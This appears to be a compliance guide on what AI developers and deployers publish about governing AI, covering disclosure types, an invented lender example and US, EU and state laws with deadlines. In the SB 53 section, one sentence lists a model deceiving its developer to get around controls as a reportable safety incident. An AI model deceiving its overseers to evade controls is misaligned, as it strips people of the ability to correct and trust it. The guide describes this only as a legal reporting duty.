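# What AI Developers and Deployers Should Publish About How They Govern AI

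## What governance disclosure is and who reads it

Governance disclosure is information an organisation publishes about who makes decisions about its AI, what rules they follow, what checks they make and what happens when something goes wrong. It typically includes the name of the executive accountable for a system, the conditions under which staff must switch it off, and an address where injured people can complain. Its readers include customers, investors, regulators, insurers, campaigners and the public. Few of them can look inside the organisation, and most have to decide whether to buy, invest, investigate or object.

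Both AI developers and AI deployers publish governance disclosures. A developer trains a model, or builds a system on one, and supplies it to others. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or services, whether or not it built the system. A software firm that sells a chatbot and also uses it to answer its own customers is both a developer and a deployer.

Laws define developers and deployers differently in borderline cases. The EU AI Act calls the developer a "provider", a term that includes anyone who has a system developed and then markets it under their own name (European Commission, *Article 3*). A retailer that commissions a chatbot and sells it under its own brand is therefore a provider, although it wrote no code. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, counts a company as a developer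 if it deliberately changes a tool so that the tool comes to influence those decisions. A company that builds a tool purely for internal use is only a deployer under the Colorado law. An organisation has to determine its role for each system before it can work out what to publish.

### Three kinds of disclosure

Governance disclosure often reaches readers mixed with technical transparency and use notices. Technical transparency is information on how a developer built a model, how it works and how it performs in tests. A use notice is a message telling people that they are dealing with AI, or that AI helped make a decision about them. BSR's *Aligning Transparency and Disclosure Practices with Human Rights Responsibilities* (2025), a guide from an organisation that advises companies on sustainable business, similarly separates company-level disclosure, which covers governance, strategy and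 risks, from disclosure about a particular model or product.

None of the three disclosures can replace another. Readers can't learn from a model's test scores who can stop a deployment when the scores turn bad, or from an organisation chart whether the model works. The use notice covers neither, but it lets people know that software was used in their case, which they might never have learned from the other two.

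*Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a report for the US civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, reviews 37 proposed methods of documenting AI and 21 empirical studies. Winecoff and Bogen point out that a record of process (which reviews took place, which risks staff acted on) contains information that nobody can deduce from the system's parts. That information is also very hard to reconstruct if nobody wrote it down at the time.

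*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of AI risks for auditors, treats governance as the main point of failure in real incidents. In its account, systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check their fairness before deployment. This judgement comes from audit experience rather than a count of incidents, so it cannot show how common the problem is, but the explanation is plausible. If nobody had to run a fairness test and nobody did, there is no bad score to find, and an outsider can discover the gap only by looking for the rule that should have required the test.

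In practice, buyers get uneven information. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets, in which companies selling AI to US state and local governments answer 23 open questions from a coalition of those governments, and scored the answers on a three-point scale. Sixteen of the 39 earned full marks on intended use, while 22 earned the lowest mark on training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, although most of those mentioned some measure of performance without giving a number. Many vendors left the question about their responsible AI strategy blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress. A city official reading these sheets would usually learn what a product was for, but would have little basis for judging whether it worked or who oversaw it. The vendors answered voluntarily and largely in public,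 which probably made them more guarded than they would be in a contract negotiation.

### An example: a lender that buys a model

Larkfield is an invented consumer lender in Colorado. It receives 30,000 loan applications a year and has bought a model from a developer to score each one from 0 to 100. Staff fast-track applications scoring above 70, a loan officer reads those from 40 to 70, and the software declines anything below 40 without a person looking at it. Larkfield is the deployer. It chose the cut-offs but did not train the model.

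| Kind of disclosure | What Larkfield could say | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical transparency | "We tested the model on past loans, taking one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid. It gave the defaulter the lower score in 80 of every 100 such pairs. For people with under two years of credit history the figure was 68." | Larkfield's own analysts, who could send people with short histories to a loan officer; a regulator's examiner, who could ask to see the test |
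| Governance disclosure | "The chief risk officer answers for the model and can suspend it the same day. The credit committee reviews a sample of automatic refusals every quarter." | An investor or consumer group, who would know whom to question and could ask what the last review found; a regulator checking whether the reviews took place |
| Use notice | "Software scores your application and may decline it without a member of staff reading it. If that happens, you can ask for a person to review the decision." | The applicant, who could ask for the review, correct an error or apply elsewhere |

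Each statement would be of little use to the other's intended reader. An applicant with a short credit history could learn from the test result that the model is less reliable for people like them, but still not know where to send an appeal. An investor who saw only the use notice would know that Larkfield relies on a model, but not whether anyone checks it.

Colorado's law will require some of this from January 1, 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The developer will have to tell Larkfield the model's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data behind it, and give instructions for monitoring and human review. Larkfield will have to notify applicants before it uses the model on them. Within thirty days of a refusal, it must explain in plain language what it decided and what part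 the model played, and on request it must offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. None of them requires Larkfield to publish the name of the person who can suspend the model, so outsiders will have to rely on Larkfield to disclose it voluntarily.

The cut-off at 40 matters more than it may seem. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, studied an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering, and compared three ways of fitting it into the hiring process:

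- The tool checks only the hard requirements, and people assess every candidate who meets them.
- Every candidate goes to the selection meeting, but the tool's ranking replaces the scores that the recruiter and the hiring manager used to give independently.
- Only candidates above a threshold go forward, and the tool excludes the rest without any person having seen them.

The tool was identical in all three arrangements, and its developer could have written the same technical documentation for each, but a rejected candidate's experience would still have been very different. Larkfield's arrangement is close to the third. If Larkfield had instead told loan officers to read every file and treat the score as one item in it, the developer's test results would have been the same. Outsiders therefore need the deployer to tell them which arrangement it has chosen.

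### Levels of access

Disclosure can be public or limited to a narrower audience. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a legal analysis, treats public disclosure as the gold standard wherever the decision-maker ultimately answers to the public, and disclosure to narrower audiences as a supplement. AI disclosure has broadly four levels.

**The public** sees what is on the website or in a published report. Applicants to Larkfield see the same material and also have a claim to information about their own case.

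**Customers**, meaning businesses that buy or build on a model, get more information. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* labels each item with its intended reader. The form is part of the code that providers of general-purpose AI models can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories should give companies building on the model the items marked for them without waiting to be asked. The Open Data Institute, which campaigns for open data, has objected that signatories need not make this documentation public.

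**Regulators** can demand information that nobody else sees, within limits. Under the same form, the EU's AI Office and national authorities receive the items meant for them only if they request them and state the legal basis and purpose.

**Auditors** see the most detailed material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on the leading AI companies, proposes giving them access to incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and the AI systems themselves. Not every auditor needs all of this access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that generalists read policies and governance documents through ordinary company systems, while technical evaluators examine the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in a clean room with no outside network.

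Governance documents fall in the easier tier there, which suggests that a company will usually have less reason to withhold its rules and responsibilities than its model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) takes a compatible view. It proposes that companies give the public a high-level governance summary and share details, such as which employees can access an unreleased model, with regulators and trusted third parties.

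The public can see things that an auditor does not, so the levels are not strictly cumulative. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that never came up in controlled tests. A debt charity that hears from fifty people Larkfield has refused might spot a pattern before Larkfield's own committee does.

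A higher level does not help if the record is missing, and even a thorough record does not help if nobody outside can see it. Winecoff and Bogen therefore distinguish documentation from transparency. Brännström and colleagues also distinguish a description of a system from access to information about it as it runs, which they compare to a manual in a drawer and a wall of live gauges. Anyone could read in a published description that Larkfield declines applications scoring below 40. Finding out that a particular application scored 38 requires access to the running system's records, which might be open only to the applicant, Larkfield or an auditor, or to nobody.

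### What it is reasonable to expect

How much a reader can fairly ask for depends first on the decision they face. Accountants and securities lawyers call a fact material if leaving it out or misstating it could change a reader's decision. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a July draft from a nonprofit that works with companies and civil society, applies this test to AI. It also uses the test to exclude facts, on the ground that long disclosures bury the ones that matter. An investor deciding whether to keep shares in Larkfield has no use for its model's version number and would rather know how much of the lending passes through the model and whether the board hears about failures. An applicant contesting a refusal may need the version number badly, because a later version might have scored them differently. The Colorado law requires lenders to give refused applicants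 a way to request it, along with the sources of the personal data used, so far as the developer has supplied the information.

The information a person can ask to see also depends on what they have a right to do about it. Brännström and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, argue that a right to correct errors is useless to someone who cannot see them.

The need for disclosure also depends on the stakes. Colorado's law covers lending but leaves out spell-checkers, calculators, routine scheduling and the sorting of customer service queries. It applies when a tool's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in it. If Larkfield used similar software only to route telephone calls, applicants would have little reason to expect a notice and the law would not require one.

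What an organisation can disclose also depends on its role. Larkfield cannot describe training data that the developer never described to it, and the developer may not know that Larkfield set its cut-off at 40. For deployers, BSR's guide suggests a minimum: how the product works, the fact that it contains AI, its intended and prohibited uses, its effects on people, what the deployer is doing about the risks, and a few key indicators. The guide concerns generative AI, but the list would suit a scoring model just as well. The guide also found in February 2025 that best practice for deployers had yet to emerge, so a deployer's disclosure will usually not match those of the big model developers.

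Size is the weakest of these grounds for saying less. Partnership on AI wants disclosures to reflect a company's size, complexity and exposure to AI, and BSR accepts that a small developer may manage only a blog post or a page of specifications. It seems right for length and format to vary with size, but a lender's small size seems a poor reason to tell a refused applicant less. A small company can also write a sentence naming the person who can suspend the model as easily as a large one can.

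### Which document for which reader

The main types of document appeared over about eight years. Model cards, which are short structured documents on a single model, were first proposed in 2018, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025). In 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public registers of the algorithms they use, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) names them among the first cities to do so. Meta then formalised the system card, a longer document on a whole AI product, arguing that risk arises in the finished system and not in the model alone. The governments' FactSheet dates from 2023, as do the first safety frameworks, which set out developers' rules for limiting severe risks from their most capable models. By early 2025 Microsoft and Google were publishing long company-wide reports on responsible AI. Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to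 publish a safety framework.

Partnership on AI has matched eight types of report to six audiences. In its key, "Primary" means the audience uses the report widely and companies often write it for them. "Relevant" means the audience often uses the report but is not its main reader. "Limited" means some of the audience may use it.

| Report | Investors | Civil society, labour and other stakeholders | Regulators | Business clients and developers | Insurers | Safety researchers |
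|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filings with the US securities regulator, or equivalent | Primary | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Primary | Limited |
| Sustainability statements under EU standards | Primary | Primary | Primary | Limited | Relevant | Limited |
| Model and system cards | Relevant | Relevant | Primary | Primary | Primary | Primary |
| Voluntary sustainability reports | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited |
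| Voluntary AI reports | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Relevant | Limited | Relevant |
| Transparency reports (user data and content policy) | Limited | Primary | Relevant | Limited | Limited | Primary |
| Reports that specific regulations require | Limited | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Relevant | Relevant |
| Incident reports | Limited | Limited | Primary | Primary | Primary | Primary |

The ratings are Partnership on AI's general analysis of who uses what. They do not measure what each audience deserves to see.

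Voluntary AI reports describe a company's governance, strategy and risk management, so Larkfield's statement about its chief risk officer would naturally go there. Their main readers are civil society and labour groups. Investors are secondary readers, even though Partnership on AI's post *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* argues that they need to know how companies oversee AI. This is probably because investors start with financial filings, which is where Partnership on AI wants companies to put material facts about AI governance. The rating for insurers is "Limited", so if Larkfield wants its insurer to know that someone can suspend the model within a day, it should say so in a filing or tell the insurer directly.

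Model and system cards have a different readership. Four of the six audiences are primary, including business clients, whose interest the table lists as the operational risk and performance of a model or system. A model card fits that interest well. Larkfield's analysts could use one to compare the developer's intended use with their own, see how the developer tested the model and decide what to test again. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, found that the features associated with popularity were those that help a practitioner understand a model, try it, trace it to related work and cite it. The researchers read 18 popular cards closely, and 12 had material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. The card has gaps even for clients, since *Blueprints of Trust* argues that adopters need to know about the risks of the whole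 system around the model. A client without technical staff may also find the card hard to use. One city finance specialist told Kuehnert and colleagues, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product solved the problem.

The table has no column for the general public; the closest is the one for civil society groups. BSR counts model cards among the disclosures aimed at the public and wants them in accessible language, but it finds that developers tend to write them for technical readers. It thinks an ordinary user is more likely to read two pages on the main risks than an 80-page system card. Plainer wording would help. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI test results, has a version for non-specialists that describes missing technical details in sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." But even a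 plainly worded developer's card would not explain to an applicant why Larkfield refused the loan, because the card describes the model as sold and the decision depended on a cut-off that Larkfield set afterwards.

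## Finding out what the law requires you to publish

Disclosure laws apply to different organisations, and some of them require documents that the public never sees. An organisation can find out what it owes by answering four questions about each model or system:

1. What is your role? Laws on the most powerful models bind the companies that train them. Laws on automated decisions mostly bind the deployers that use software to judge people.
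2. How large are you, and how large is the model? The heaviest duties on developers start above set levels of revenue or computing power. Colorado's law on automated decisions has no size threshold, so a small charity can owe the same notices as a bank.
3. Where do you operate? The location of customers and affected people usually matters more than the location of the head office. The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, and also those whose systems' output people use there.
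4. Who is entitled to the information? It may be the public, a regulator, a business customer or one affected person.

People often skip the last question, and then either publish something they only had to file or assume that a filed document is public.

Larkfield, the invented Colorado lender, trained no model, so the laws on frontier models (the largest and most capable ones) don't apply to it. It lends only in Colorado, so the EU Act doesn't apply either. It uses software to decide on loans, so Colorado's law requires it to give applicants notices. Its supplier built a small scoring model, far below any frontier threshold, and must give Larkfield documents but doesn't have to publish anything.

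### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). California's technology department must review these definitions every year and can recommend changes.

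Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the contents in its analysis of the bill: the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. A developer can put this in a model card or system card instead of writing a separate document. The duty begins when someone outside the company gets access to the model, so a model that only employees use needs no transparency report.

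Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days along with the reasons for it. Their transparency reports must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

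Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. This summary goes only to the state. An earlier version of the bill would have made this information public, but lawmakers removed that requirement after opposition.

For example, a start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had $300 million in revenue last year must publish the short transparency report for each release, but it does not have to publish a safety framework. If its revenue passes $500 million in 2027, it becomes a large developer in 2028.

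Developers of both sizes must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

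The law exempts these reports from California's public records act, so the public will not see them. The state will begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by January 1, 2027, but an investor who wants to know whether a particular company had an incident would have to hear it from the company.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a maximum that lawmakers cut from $10 million. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, this penalty applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited false statement, or break their own framework. The start-up above would therefore have duties under SB 53 but would not face this penalty. For a large developer, one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity and the risk of repeated violations probably matter more to these companies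 than a single fine.

SB 53 also sets no standard for how safe a model must be. According to the committee's analysis, developers need only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. One weakness of the law is that it makes vague promises legally safer than precise ones, because large developers must follow the frameworks they publish.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) conclude that the remaining differences between the two laws are minor but meaningful.

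The most practical difference between New York's RAISE Act and California's law is the deadline for reporting incidents. New York gives developers 72 hours, while California usually gives 15 days. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) also notes that New York has a new oversight office and California does not. Fines under the RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Governor Hochul's office. Unlike California's law, the act has no whistleblower protections, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

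Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. It is the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the duties on whistleblowers and on disclosure to the state begin on January 1, 2027, and that the framework and audit duties for large developers begin on January 1, 2028.

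*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the annual audits, which will check whether a company has complied with its own framework. The audits make it riskier for a company to ignore its published commitments, but the company can still set itself an easy standard because it writes the framework that the auditor uses. New York's legislature passed a similar audit duty, but negotiators removed it after months of industry pressure.

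MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three states as nearly identical, so a large developer can write one framework for all three. A sensible plan would be to use the 72-hour incident deadline everywhere, follow California's 24-hour rule for emergencies, and start collecting evidence for the Illinois auditor well before 2028.

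### What the EU requires from model developers

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, 2025. For models already on the market by then, providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Most of the information the Act requires goes to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, or to firms that build on them.

The only document clearly meant for the public is a summary of the content used to train the model, which each provider must publish using a template from the AI Office. The template covers the main types and sources of data but does not require a list of every work. Even most developers that release their models openly and are exempt from other documentation must publish this summary.

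The provider must give technical documentation only to the AI Office, on request, and to firms building on the model. Developers of open-source models do not have to give it to either, unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers of these models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Those that sign the EU Code of Practice agree to send the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. Under the Code, an initial incident report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

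The signatory's duty to the public is much weaker. It must publish summarised versions of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSIS lists publishing a safety framework among the measures common to all nine sets of rules it compared, but the requirements differ. The EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the American laws, while California gives the public a stronger claim to see the framework. A European customer may well learn more from a document that a developer published to comply with California law than from anything the Code required it to publish.

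The EU's enforcement powers are far stronger. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and restrict them or order their withdrawal from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that has not signed the Code must follow the same law and show in some other way that it complies.

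### What the EU requires from deployers

The EU already requires some use notices. Since August 2, 2026, a deployer that publishes a deepfake has had to disclose that AI made or altered it. The same applies to AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Deployers must also tell people when they use systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric traits. The developer of a chatbot, rather than the deployer, must design it so that people know they are talking to AI.

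The EU has postponed the heavier duties, which apply to "high-risk" systems. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the start date for listed uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It also moved the date for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Guides published before July 2026 will list the wrong deadlines.

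Once the duties apply, a deployer will have to tell people when a high-risk system from the list makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the system. This duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They send the results to a national supervisory authority, but private companies do not have to publish them.

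Developers of most listed high-risk systems must register them in an EU database. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems and include a summary of their impact assessment. Most of the database will be public, but systems for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section.

If Larkfield started lending in Ireland in 2028, it would have to assess its scoring model's effects on applicants' rights and send the results to the Irish authority. It would also have to tell applicants about the model. As a private company, it would not have to register its use of the model, but its supplier would register the model. An Irish consumer group could find the model in the database, but might not be able to tell from it that Larkfield used the model.

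### Colorado's replaced act

Colorado's 2024 AI act, the best-known American law on high-risk AI, will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026), though many compliance guides still describe it. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, weeks before the 2024 act was due to start on June 30. The 2024 act would have required each deployer to state on its website what types of high-risk systems it used, how it managed the risk of discrimination, and what information it collected.

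The new law no longer requires the website statement. It also drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The remaining requirements are mostly notices to individuals and documents that developers give to deployers. Losing the website statements is a considerable setback for outsiders such as journalists and consumer groups, who could have used them to compare companies without waiting for someone to receive a refusal.

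Under the new law, the Colorado General Assembly lets Larkfield give its first notice publicly, through a prominent notice or link near the place where customers apply. The notice need only tell people that Larkfield uses such a tool and how to find out more. Larkfield must give the later explanation after refusing an applicant, and sometimes also after offering an interest rate so much worse than similar customers get that it effectively shuts the applicant out.

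US federal credit law already requires lenders to send a notice when they refuse an application. Larkfield can use the same notice for Colorado if it contains everything the state requires. Larkfield would probably need to add an explanation of the model's role and instructions for getting more information or a human review. Larkfield and its supplier must keep records showing compliance for at least three years, and the supplier must tell Larkfield about material updates to the model.

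Each violation can cost up to $20,000. If a court counted each applicant separately, 100 missing explanations could cost Larkfield $2 million. Until 2030, though, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem if it can be fixed, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

xAI's lawsuit leaves some doubt about enforcement from January 1, 2027. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended. But the company sued in April over the 2024 act, and it's not clear that a suspension in that case would protect anyone from the new law. The attorney general's draft rules of October 6 keep the January date, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still treated it as the deadline in late November. Companies should plan on the law applying.

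Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the duties to begin at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw rightly objects that this promise doesn't bind later decisions. But most of the duties are in the statute that Polis signed in May, so a lender can draft most of its notices without waiting for the rules.

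### California's rules on automated decisions

California has separate rules on automated decisions that also start on January 1, 2027. They apply only to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law, which are those that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information.

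California also defines an automated decision more narrowly than Colorado. Its rules cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human judgement, while Colorado's law can cover a tool that only helps a person decide. Human review takes a system outside California's rules only if the reviewer understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

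Suppose Larkfield grew enough to meet the revenue threshold and began hiring in California. The rules would apply if its software rejected some job applicants without anyone reading their applications. They would not apply if a trained manager read every application and could overrule the software, although Colorado's law could still cover that arrangement for applicants in Colorado.

Where California's rules do apply, they require more information at the start. Before or when it collects the data, the business must explain which categories of personal information affect the result, what output the system produces, how the business uses that output, and what part people play. It must also describe the right to opt out and what happens to people who use it. Zweifel-Keegan notes that a business can offer a human appeal instead of the opt-out, and that some hiring and admissions tools are exempt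 from the opt-out requirement. A company operating in both states could use one longer notice for everyone, but it would also have to provide the explanation Colorado requires after a refusal.

### Federal proposals

Congress has passed no general law requiring AI developers to publish how they govern their models. The Trump administration wants a light national standard that would override state AI laws. Two earlier attempts in Congress to override them failed (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that called for a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and that set out possible limits on federal funding for states with burdensome ones. The order does not itself repeal any state laws, so companies still have to comply with them.

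The main bill in the House of Representatives began as a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Haworth feared that states would lose present and future laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection.

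The sponsors then narrowed the bill and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new substantive duties on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier models, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The bill would also let the federal government restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchasing. Trahan's office reports that this change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft.

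Senate negotiators have been working on a different text. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their September draft would place a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

Supporters of a single federal law argue that companies cannot easily follow fifty sets of rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counts nearly 1,200 AI bills introduced in the states and 150 enacted. Supporters add that a national law would protect people in states without AI laws. Opponents answer that states can act faster than Congress and try different ideas, and that a weak federal law would keep states from filling its gaps.

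The argument about conflicting rules is weaker for frontier models than the number of bills suggests, because California, New York and Illinois already require much the same things. Laws on automated decisions, such as Colorado's and California's, conflict more clearly, but the FRONTIER Act would largely leave those alone. The opponents' worry about gaps is more convincing here. Illinois added independent audits to an approach that two other states had already adopted. If Congress had barred new duties a year earlier without requiring audits itself, Illinois could not have added them.

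None of this changes the January deadlines yet. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, shows the FRONTIER Act still in committee as of September. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and members of the next one would have to reintroduce any unfinished bill.

### Duties and deadlines

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | All frontier developers | Public | At or before each new or substantially modified release, since January 1, 2026 |
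| SB 53 safety framework | Large frontier developers | Public | Since January 1, 2026; yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
| SB 53 summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | California Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| SB 53 incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in emergencies | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
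| RAISE Act safety framework | Large frontier developers | Public | From January 1, 2027 |
| RAISE Act incident report | Developers covered by the act | New York State | 72 hours, from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois safety framework | Large frontier developers | Public | From January 1, 2028 |
| Illinois annual audit | Large frontier developers | Independent auditor, who checks compliance | From January 1, 2028 |
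| EU training-content summary | Providers of general-purpose models | Public | On release; by August 2, 2027 for models on the market before August 2, 2025 |
| EU technical documentation | Same providers, except for most open-source models | AI Office on request; firms building on the model | Same dates as the training-content summary |
| EU Code safety framework and model reports | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | AI Office in full; public in summary where necessary | Model report normally due by release |
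| EU notices on deepfakes and some AI-written text | Deployers | People who see the content | Since August 2, 2026 |
| EU notices on listed high-risk uses | Deployers | Affected people; workers and their representatives | From December 2, 2027 |
| EU impact assessment | Public bodies, providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | National authority | Before first use, from December 2, 2027 |
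| EU registration of listed high-risk systems | Developers; deployers that are public authorities | EU database, mostly public | Before sale or use, from December 2, 2027 |
| Colorado documentation | Developers of decision tools | Deployers | From January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado notice before use | Deployers | People facing a covered decision | Before the tool influences the decision, from January 1, 2027 |
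| Colorado explanation | Deployers | People who receive an adverse outcome | Within 30 days of the decision, from January 1, 2027 |
| California notice on automated decisions | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Consumers, including job applicants | At or before data collection, from January 1, 2027 |

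## Writing a public statement of how the organisation governs AI

A governance statement is an organisation's public account of how it governs all the AI it builds or uses, rather than just one system. It can be a web page, a chapter of an annual report or a separate publication. Few laws require one from a private company that only uses AI, and Colorado's new law does not, so the author usually has to decide what to include.

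### Deciding what is material

Companies that report to investors already use materiality to decide what to disclose. A fact is material if omitting or misstating it could change a reader's decision. The definition that Partnership on AI takes from existing reporting standards also covers obscuring a fact, for instance by placing it deep in a long report.

Financial materiality concerns investors, lenders and other creditors, who want to know about the company's prospects. Impact materiality concerns civil society groups, governments and others who want to know about effects on people, society and the environment. Suppose Larkfield's model refuses loans to about 180 creditworthy people a year. If the company earns $300 on a typical loan, it loses about $54,000 a year, which would hardly interest an investor. The refusals could matter a great deal to the 180 people, some of whom may have needed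 the money to repair the car they drive to work. If most of them belonged to one ethnic group, Larkfield could face lawsuits, and investors would need to know about the refusals too.

The EU's sustainability reporting standards require companies to consider both kinds of materiality. The standards of the International Sustainability Standards Board cover only the financial kind, and those of the Global Reporting Initiative only impact. None of them has a standard on AI, so companies have to fit AI in under the general rules. Partnership on AI wrote its July 2026 recommendations to help with this. They have four parts:

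- Governance: how the board oversees AI, and which managers answer for it.
- Strategy: how AI affects the company's business and finances, how its plans affect other people, and what those people think of them.
- Management of impacts, risks and opportunities: how the company finds them, ranks them and deals with them.
- Metrics and targets: how the company tracks whether its approach works.

Companies don't have to arrange their reports this way, and they should leave out anything that isn't material, even if a reporting standard lists it. Partnership on AI warns that readers are "unlikely to find long descriptions of internal company structures to be material". This is good advice, because a reader who knows the names of four committees still doesn't know which one can stop a deployment. But the draft's own tables of points to consider run to about six pages, and a company that answered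 every line would produce the kind of document Partnership on AI warns against.

The weakness of materiality as a test is that the company applies it to itself. A manager who finds a fact embarrassing may honestly come to think that nobody needs it. To guard against this, the company can list three or four decisions that outsiders have to make, such as whether to contest a refusal, and check whether each omitted fact would affect any of them.

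### What to write on each item

Board oversight is the item that companies most easily fill with empty statements of good intentions, such as "Our board is committed to the responsible use of AI." A useful statement names the committee, the information it receives and something it decided: "The board's risk committee receives a report on the scoring model every quarter. In May it rejected a proposal to refuse all applications scoring below 45 instead of 40." The decision is the most valuable part because it shows that the board does more than receive reports.

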